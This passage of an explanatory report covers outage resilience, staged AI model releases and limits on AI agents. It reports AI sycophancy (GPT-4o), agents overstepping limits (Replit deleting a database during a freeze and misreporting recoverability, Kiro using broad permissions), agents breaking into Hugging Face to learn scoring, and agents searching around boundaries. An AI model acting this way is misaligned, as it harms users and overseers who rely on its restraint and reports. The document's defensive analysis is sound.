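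Both outages spread between zones but stayed within one region. Zones in one region share a network and compete for the same spare capacity, whereas regions share much less. A customer who had already reserved enough servers in the other London zones was better off than one who tried to rent them that morning. Google's blank policy did cross region boundaries in June 2025. Those boundaries seem to contain power and cable faults better than faults in data that Google copies everywhere.

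### Whether safeguards cause accidents

The London controllers illustrate Perrow's point that safeguards add complexity. The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes how backups can make a system less safe. A single cause can disable all the backups, people may neglect a task because they expect somebody else to do it, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

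Adding a copy of a service can make a total outage more likely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, and 2% of those failures spread to all the other copies, for example through bad data. The chance of a total outage is 1% with one copy and falls to about 0.05% with two, but rises to 0.06% with three. With two copies, independent failures already rarely cause a total outage, and the third copy adds another source of failures that spread.

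Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited backup equipment, overlapping duties, constant training and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem act regardless of rank. In their view, redundancy works if people maintain it and practise using it. Sagan answered that studying only successful organizations cannot show why they succeeded, since others may have had the same habits and failed.

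Recent outages support part of the objection. Some began with a safeguard: Cloudflare's kill switch in December 2025, its cleanup task two months later, and the duplicate DNS programs at AWS. Safeguards made others worse, as when AWS's health checks removed working equipment or Flagsmith's canary alarms blocked a repair. In London the second controller did no harm but gave no protection. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* describes a similar case in the same region in July 2022, when several redundant cooling systems failed together in extreme heat.

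Uber offers a mild example of Sagan's point about risk. After drills showed that failover worked, Uber removed about a million processor cores, which left less spare capacity to absorb problems from a new unsafe dependency. It did this deliberately and keeps checking for such dependencies, but its safety now depends on those checks continuing.

The examples all come from outages, and no one writes a report when a bulkhead prevents one, so the examples do not show that safeguards do more harm than good. The Kinesis cell manager caused a failure in 2024, for instance, but the cells also confined the failure of Kinesis itself to one cell.

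Most of the safeguards at fault in the examples, however, were ones that detect a condition, interpret it, and then move traffic or change settings. A fixed limit, such as 20 calls, can fail in far fewer ways. Fixed limits can still cause outages, as Cloudflare's limit of 200 features did in November 2025, but it is easier to test what happens when a program reaches one. The booking company should probably start with limits and separation, and cap how much any automatic repair can change before a person looks at it.

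### What the safeguards cost

Companies rarely publish the full cost of this work. The available figures come mostly from large ones:

| Cost | Published example |
|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Before its redesign, Uber used about 20% of its processor capacity on average |
| Slower releases | A typical change at Amazon takes four or five business days to reach every region |
| Migration | Slack needed a year and a half to move its most critical services |
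| Staff | Uber's redesign took two years and a central team of about 50 engineers |
| Extra copies | Airbnb runs 30 groups of gateway servers |

Uber's redesign reduced the first of these costs. Average processor use rose from 20% to 31%, and the company gave up 1.025 million of its roughly 4 million cores. That is roughly 10,000 cores per person-year of work by the central team, not counting the work of the many product teams that had to repair their own programs. Uber aims to keep 1.3 times the capacity it needs at peak instead of twice.

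Uber achieves part of the saving by stopping data analysis and machine-learning jobs during a failover to free their computers. Bansal and colleagues say that the cost of these interruptions deserves further study. Uber could not rent the missing capacity instead, because no large cloud provider would guarantee hundreds of thousands of cores within minutes.

Many of these safeguards make no sense for a small service. In *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, Gergely argues that staged configuration slows development and every deployment, while its benefits are invisible when it works. He thinks smaller companies should usually do without it.

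The arithmetic often supports Gergely's advice. Suppose a small ticket shop earns $200 an hour and loses ten hours a year to outages. If cells prevented half of that, they would save $1,000 a year, which might pay for a day or two of an engineer's time. The shop should decline cells, a second region and automated canary analysis. It should still set timeouts, limit retries, test its backups and know how to restore the previous version, since these take hours or days to arrange. If it has several servers, trying a new setting on one of them for a few minutes also takes little effort, so Gergely's advice applies better to a full rollout system than to staging changes in general.

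Lost revenue is the wrong measure of an outage's harm when other people suffer it. A small company that dispatches ambulances might earn no more than the ticket shop, but an hour's outage could kill people, so it should pay for a second region or a manual procedure that its staff practise. The ticket shop should reconsider cells once it is large enough that one customer's requests could stop sales for thousands of others.

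## Releasing AI models in stages

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text by repeatedly predicting likely next tokens. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model. Companies regularly replace the weights and the instructions and software around them, and a bad replacement can reach every user as quickly as any other faulty release.

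AI companies use the term "staged release" for two procedures. In one, a company sends a small share of its traffic to a new model to check whether it works. In the other, it gives a powerful model to selected users first because others might use it to do harm. A random 1% of users is a good first group for finding faults but a poor one for preventing misuse. If 100 of a service's users want to attack other people's computers, a random 1% has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

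| Step | Sharing traffic | Restricting access |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Compare the new model's answers with the old one's | Measure how much harm the model could help someone do |
| Duplicated traffic | Compare answers that customers never see | Count how often the misuse filters would block honest requests |
| First live group | A random 1% of customers | Organizations that the company has vetted |
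| Widening | The new model's answers are at least as good | Safeguards are ready, or defenders have had time to prepare |
| Rollback | Return traffic to the old model | Withdraw access, though users keep what they have learned |

### Testing a new model on live traffic

Suppose the booking company has an assistant that handles 50,000 customer conversations a day, and wants to switch it to a new model. The company's engineers first run both models on saved questions whose correct answers staff have checked. They then send the new model copies of live questions, with its access to refunds and bookings turned off. Next they use the new model for 1% of customers, with a hash to keep each customer on the same model, and raise the share to 10%, 30% and 100%.

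Duplicated traffic is a weaker test for AI models than for searches. A customer's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so only the opening question tests the new model fairly. Models also usually pick among likely tokens at random, so two good answers can differ in every sentence. Software therefore can't identify bad answers just by looking for differences, and bad answers don't produce error codes.

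Somebody therefore has to judge the answers. If 5% of the old model's answers are wrong and 6% of the new one's are, the canary formula requires about 8,100 answers from each. The 1% group holds 500 conversations a day, so with one judged answer per conversation it needs 16 days, whereas the booking program's canary needed only four minutes to detect a doubling of failed requests. A person who checks 60 answers an hour would spend about 270 hours on the two sets. Another language model could judge them faster, but it may overlook the same mistakes. Customers' ratings take even less work to collect, but customers can give a bad answer a high rating because they liked it.

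### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes to training. In one stage of training, software scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these scores. It had also worked on the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

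Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations raised no general concern, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. In a small live comparison, or A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who talk with each model before its release, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

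A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test OpenAI ran relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings. More data would only have made it surer that people liked the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

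A slower rollout might have limited the harm. OpenAI took about a day to release the update to everyone and two more to conclude that something was wrong. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if OpenAI had held the update at 1% of users over that weekend, roughly 5 million weekly users would have had it. But it would have received about a hundredth of the complaints, which might have made them harder to notice among the usual ones.

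Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying ones. The rollback could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

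OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy, to try some models on volunteers first, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The last promise is the most useful against faults nobody has thought to measure. It could also stop good releases, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well.

### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

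The sycophantic update changed the model itself, but faults in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the service behind its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September |
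| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Likely tokens missing from consideration | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of them.

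About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many messages. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each message had been routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

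An earlier repair had hidden the third fault. Anthropic's chips used different numerical precision at different steps, so the steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one form of the problem. The following August, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, exposing a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain models and batch sizes, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

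Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to canary groups first, but it says these missed the faults for several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that makes an error and then corrects it gets full marks on a programming test that checks only the finished code. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The load-balancing change looked harmless, and when complaints rose on the day of its release, engineers did not immediately connect the two.

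Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which made the complaints harder to interpret. The second and third faults occurred on TPUs, and neither affected customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Misrouting affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Users therefore reported different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

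Mixing chips also had a benefit. A bug in the software that prepares programs for TPUs cannot disable Nvidia's chips, so it is less likely to become a common-mode failure. A company that uses several kinds of chip can keep this benefit and make diagnosis easier by recording the chip, software version and server group with every answer, so that engineers can sort complaints by each.

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The continuous evaluations matter more for the routing fault, because no test of the model before release could have found it.

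### Claude Code, spring 2026

Anthropic had to explain another decline in quality the following April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the programming tool and related products:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the model's default reasoning effort to make it respond faster. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
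- On 26 March, it released code that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. In combination with other changes to the prompt, this made the model worse at programming.

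The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The prompt change had gone through several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

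Tests can easily miss a small drop in a model's success rate. If a model normally completes 70% of its test tasks, then under the canary formula, detecting a fall to 67% takes about 3,800 tasks per version. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a few hundred tasks could still give the wrong result.

The more sensitive evaluations that Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent these problems, although the faults were in a different layer of its software. It has now promised longer waits and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Engineers need to treat a change to a line in a prompt or a default setting as a release, as with Cloudflare's data files, even though the program and the weights stay the same.

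### Giving powerful models to selected users first

GPT-2 is an early example of restricting a model because of what people might do with it. OpenAI published it in four sizes between February and November 2019, smallest first, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could pause between stages but could not undo a release. In the main examples from 2026, companies kept the weights on servers they controlled and let users send requests.

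On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. Willison (2026) reports that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 partner organizations with early access, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

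Within weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to search over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were serious. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. The first stage had shown that software safety was now limited more by how quickly flaws were fixed than by how quickly they were found.

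Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic says that many reports were still within the usual 90-day period for repairs, and that publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. That risk is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret for a while, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to check the totals.

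On 2 June 2026, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations that met its security requirements, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic said its safeguards were now robust enough. It had been improving them for months and may have finished testing them that week, but anyone who relied on its earlier statement would have expected a longer wait.

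Glasswing's partners were also the wrong people to test those safeguards. Anthropic had chosen them for their good intentions, so they could show how useful the model was to defenders but not how well it would resist attackers. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried new cyber safeguards on a less capable public model, Opus 4.7, which is a sensible way to stage the safeguards separately from the model. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to Opus 4.8.

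Restricting access also requires a reliable way to tell users apart. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

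OpenAI used restricted access and filters for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, with organizations in a programme for defenders to get access next.

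The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra was due to reach paying customers within days of its first release to selected organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is long enough to find a serious technical fault but not to learn much about misuse, so OpenAI was relying mainly on its pre-release tests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

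These measures hinder honest users. OpenAI warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized. Companies may also have mixed motives when they decide whom to trust. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

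### Where models differ from other software

Some harm takes longer to appear than the bake times companies use for code. A user may enjoy a flattering assistant for weeks before it contributes to a bad decision. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. It could have kept 1% of users on the previous version for a month after each update and compared the two groups without delaying the next release. Ratings would not reveal the harm, so the company would also have to ask users how the model's advice had turned out.

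Cells give little protection against a flaw in the weights, because every cell runs a copy of the same model. A message that tricks the booking company's assistant into promising a free ticket will probably work in every cell. Staggered updates help only if the old version lacks the flaw.

People also adapt to a model. Customers learn how to phrase questions for one model, so a better one can seem worse until they adjust. Attackers keep looking for ways around a filter, so it may fail months after passing its tests even if the company has changed nothing. OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, which made the same degree of flattery more dangerous. A company therefore has to keep testing the version in use and update the tests as people find new uses for it.

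Models with published weights are the hardest to release in stages. An article from the Marketing AI Institute quotes the objection that nobody could have rolled back GPT-4o's update if the model had been open source. Each user could have returned to an earlier version, but the developer could not have made anyone else do so. Users can also remove any filters that come with a published model. They have the advantage that no supplier can withdraw a model they have downloaded, but the developer has to make publication the last stage, after any tests with restricted access.

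### Pinning versions and rolling back

A company that rents a model can still protect itself from many of these faults with version pinning, which means naming an exact version and using it until the company chooses another. The booking company can then try a new version on its own questions before any customer sees it. It should also note when the supplier may withdraw the old version. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, for example, gives an end-of-life date no earlier than one year after the model's launch.

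Pinning would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026. To keep working when a model becomes unavailable, a company needs a second model, preferably from a different supplier. It should use that model a little every day, as it should any fallback.

Pinning a model also doesn't keep constant everything that affects its answers. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected models whose names had not changed, and its faults in 2026 came from settings, a prompt and the handling of old sessions. The booking company should give its model, prompt and settings a single version number and release them together. It can also ask the assistant the same 200 questions every night. This is too few questions to detect a small decline, but if 5% of answers contained foreign characters, at least one of the 200 answers would almost certainly contain them.

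The speed of a rollback depends on whether the old model is still loaded. Suppose the assistant runs on 20 servers that each take ten minutes to load a model, and the company can spare only four at a time. Restoring the old model everywhere takes 50 minutes. Changing the prompt takes seconds, so it makes sense to try that first if it might help, as OpenAI did. Keeping the old model loaded on a few servers until the bake time ends would let the company immediately move its most sensitive conversations, such as those about refunds, back to that model.

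After a rollback, the old model will read what the new one wrote in conversations still in progress and may continue in the same way, so the company may have to restart those conversations. If the new model promised refunds to customers who were not entitled to them, the company will also have to decide whether to pay.

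## Limiting what AI agents can reach and how fast they act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that edit files, change databases or issue refunds. It carries out a task in many steps without a person choosing each one. A chatbot's wrong answer affects a system only if someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake changes the system directly, and the agent may make hundreds more changes before anyone notices.

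Most of the protections for ordinary software have a counterpart for agents:

| Ordinary software | Counterpart for an agent | Example at the booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Bulkhead | Separate credentials and environments | The refund agent cannot edit prices |
| Rate limit | Caps on changes, spending and deletions | At most $500 of refunds a day |
| Circuit breaker | Automatic stop | The agent loses access after five bad changes in its last 100 |
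| Rollback | Reversible operations | Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Staged rollout | Approval for wide-reaching changes | A person approves any change to more than one concert |

### Separate credentials and environments

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that determine what a program may do. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose tools build software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything.

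The warnings failed because the agent still had permission to change the data. SaaStr had not realized that the app's development and live versions used the same database, so the agent's experiments could reach real records. The agent then wrongly claimed that the data could not be restored. SaaStr calls this deception, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. According to Fortune (2025), Jason Lemkin, who was building the app, thought the agent might have invented the answer or not known better. He restored the data himself. A company should keep its recovery instructions where staff can read them without asking the agent.

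Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Replit's *Development and production databases* explains that its agent can now read live data through a copy but cannot change it. However, a few older apps may still use one database for both purposes. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database also reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. The protection therefore depends partly on the user reading the warning. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the column's data.

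### Amazon's disputed outages

An agent that borrows an engineer's credentials can do whatever the engineer can. The Financial Times reported that this contributed to a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs approval from two people, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

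Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the event affected one service, which helps customers track their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Financial Times' sources also described a second outage, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second happened elsewhere in Amazon. An employee quoted by The Stack called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

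The two accounts of the December event can both be true. Excessive permissions do no harm until somebody uses them, and an agent may attempt a drastic repair that an engineer would hesitate to make. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy under either account.

A second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts press reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated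 internal wiki.

Reports of Amazon's response conflict too. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that less experienced engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules. Roytburg also cites a report that a senior executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

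Outsiders cannot tell how many of these incidents AI contributed to. Amazon acknowledges one, and by its account a person made the change, so restricting the AI tool's access would not have prevented it. But Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how much any single change can affect would have helped, whether the idea for the change came from a person or a model.

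### Capping changes, spending and deletions

Suppose the booking company has an agent that corrects concert listings. It makes 60 changes a minute, and 1% of them are harmful. If an alarm alerts staff after 30 minutes, the agent has made 1,800 changes by then, of which 18 are harmful. If it must stop for review after every 100 changes, it makes one harmful change on average before each review. This limit helps even more if the agent has misunderstood its task and every change is harmful, since it then makes 100 harmful changes instead of 1,800.

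If a reviewer needs six seconds per change, the cap slows the agent from 3,600 changes an hour to about 510, because each batch of 100 takes the agent 100 seconds and the reviewer ten minutes. Checking only 20 changes in each batch would raise the speed to about 1,640 an hour, but a single harmful change would have an 80% chance of being missed. The cap limits how much damage can accumulate before each review, but it does not make the agent more accurate.

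One command can delete a whole table, so the number of changes is a poor measure of harm. The company needs separate caps on records deleted, money spent and messages sent. The token bucket it uses for ticket resellers would work for all three. The caps should also cover all of a team's agents together, because 20 agents that can each refund $500 a day can refund $10,000 a day in total.

### Stopping an agent automatically

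An automatic stop works like a circuit breaker. Suppose the booking company's software can detect half of all harmful changes and stops the agent when it detects five among the last 100 changes. If a faulty model update raises the share of harmful changes from 1% to 20%, the software detects harm in about one of every ten changes. It stops the agent after about 50 seconds, by which time the agent has made about ten harmful changes. At the usual 1%, the software detects only about five harmful changes in every 1,000, so the stop rarely interrupts normal work.

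The kill switch should rely on evidence that the agent does not produce, such as failed payments or double-booked seats. It should cancel the agent's credentials instead of sending it an instruction, because the switch must not depend on the agent obeying. Unlike a circuit breaker, it should not reset itself. A person should find out why the agent did damage before restarting it, then review its next few changes one by one.

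Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. For example, an agent stopped while moving a city's concerts between cells may leave two copies that both accept sales. The company should divide such tasks into steps that each leave the system in a usable state.

### Reversible operations and approval

Late detection matters less if staff can undo the change. Replit keeps a removed database for seven days before erasing it permanently. Vanlightly, a software engineer, reports that days after the SaaStr deletion, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. Backups have to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete both a database and its backups can make the loss permanent.

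Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password, cannot be undone. The booking company could hold an agent's emails for ten minutes before sending them, to give the automatic stop time to act. A person should approve in advance each change that is both irreversible and wide-reaching.

Approval works only if requests are rare. A reviewer facing 60 changes a minute would have one second for each and would soon approve everything without reading it. If only one change in 1,000 needs approval, the agent sends about four requests an hour, and the reviewer can read them properly. The system being changed should enforce the approval rule. If only the agent's own software enforces it, an agent with borrowed permissions can bypass it, as Kiro reportedly did.

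### Errors that spread among agents

When a company divides a task among several agents that read one another's messages, one agent's error can mislead the rest. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of agents and counted how many came to repeat it or rely on it. On average, 82% to 100% of the agents had done so by the end, depending on how the team was organized.

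Their model resembles those for infectious disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability *β*, and drops it with probability *δ*. If every agent reads the messages of *d* others and few have adopted the claim so far, the number that have is multiplied each round by about:

*1 − δ + βd*

For teams without a leader, the researchers estimated *β* as 0.37 and *δ* as 0.025. At those values, in a team of five agents that all read one another (*d* = 4), the number of agents holding the false claim initially grows 2.5-fold each round. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (*δ* = 1), the number would still initially grow 1.5-fold. The company therefore can't rely only on agents to correct themselves and must also reduce what passes between them. Xie and colleagues added software that checks the messages,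 which kept the claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

Errors in shared information do more damage to a team's final answers than errors that reach one agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six team structures with three models. A factual error in one agent's input reduced the accuracy of the team's answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the input that all agents shared reduced it by 16 to 27. This is a common-mode failure, and the result suggests that a company should check an internal wiki before letting every agent read it.

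The drop of 2 to 4 points looks small beside the spread that Xie and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. An agent can repeat a false claim that does not affect the final answer. Many of the teams' answers were also wrong to begin with. One team answered only 38% of questions correctly before the researchers added any errors, and 8% after they added an error to the shared input.

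A coordinator that checks the other agents' work can help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure and reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but 4.4 times with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

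The benefit also depends on the task. Teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but 50% lower on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. The agents all share the coordinator, so its messages need checking too. In the centralized teams that Xie and colleagues tested, the false claim eventually reached every agent.

### Agents as a source of traffic

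Agents can overload a service even when each one behaves correctly. GitHub (2026), which stores code for software developers, attributes its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic programming. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 had concluded it needed to prepare for 30 times its current scale.

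GitHub had an outage lasting 7 hours and 47 minutes on 17 August 2026. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* explains that traffic reached a new peak and a critical component could not handle it. Errors in Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, then made client programs retry repeatedly, which added traffic during the recovery. Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. The outage shows that rapid growth can overload a service, but it is weaker evidence about agents, because GitHub does not say how much of the August peak came from them.

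GitHub's remedies are the usual ones for overload: more capacity, retry budgets and fewer shared dependencies. As with any general surge, limiting each customer is not enough. If 1,000 of the booking company's customers had agents checking for returned tickets three times a second, they would use up its spare capacity without any of them exceeding the resellers' limit of five a second. The company could notify agents when tickets become available so they don't have to keep checking. When it is overloaded, it could also reject agents' searches before people's.

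### Random faults and goal-directed agents

Engineers designed bulkheads to contain faults such as a slow database, which may fill its own pool of threads but will not search for another pool. But an AI agent that meets a barrier while pursuing a goal may try another route, including one that nobody thought to block.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible routes around a boundary and engineers have left one open by mistake. If a random fault occurs once a week and follows one of these routes by chance, one will get through about every 19 years on average. An agent that tries a different route every second will find the gap in about eight minutes on average. Engineers multiply probabilities for independent hardware faults, but doing the same for an agent can make a boundary look far safer than it is. Cells with the same rules would all have the same gap.

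METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

People who think the practices carry over can reply that an agent's search leaves a record of refused attempts. If the booking company's software cancels an agent's credentials after five refused attempts, the agent in the example has only a 0.5% chance of finding the gap first. Caps also limit the damage whether a harmful change comes from a mistake or a search. On this view, the company should keep its controls but treat refused attempts as a warning. It should also have people or other agents look for ways around each boundary, since ordinary fault injection tests only the failures that engineers think of.

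People who doubt the analogy can object that an agent may find a gap on its first attempt, or use a permitted action in an unexpected way, so that no attempt is refused. They would therefore judge an agent by the most harm its credentials allow, not by its average error rate. The refund agent passes this test if its cap is secure, because the company can afford to lose $500 a day. An agent that can change access rules fails, because it could remove the other limits. The company would have to withhold that permission even from an agent that had made thousands of changes without a mistake.
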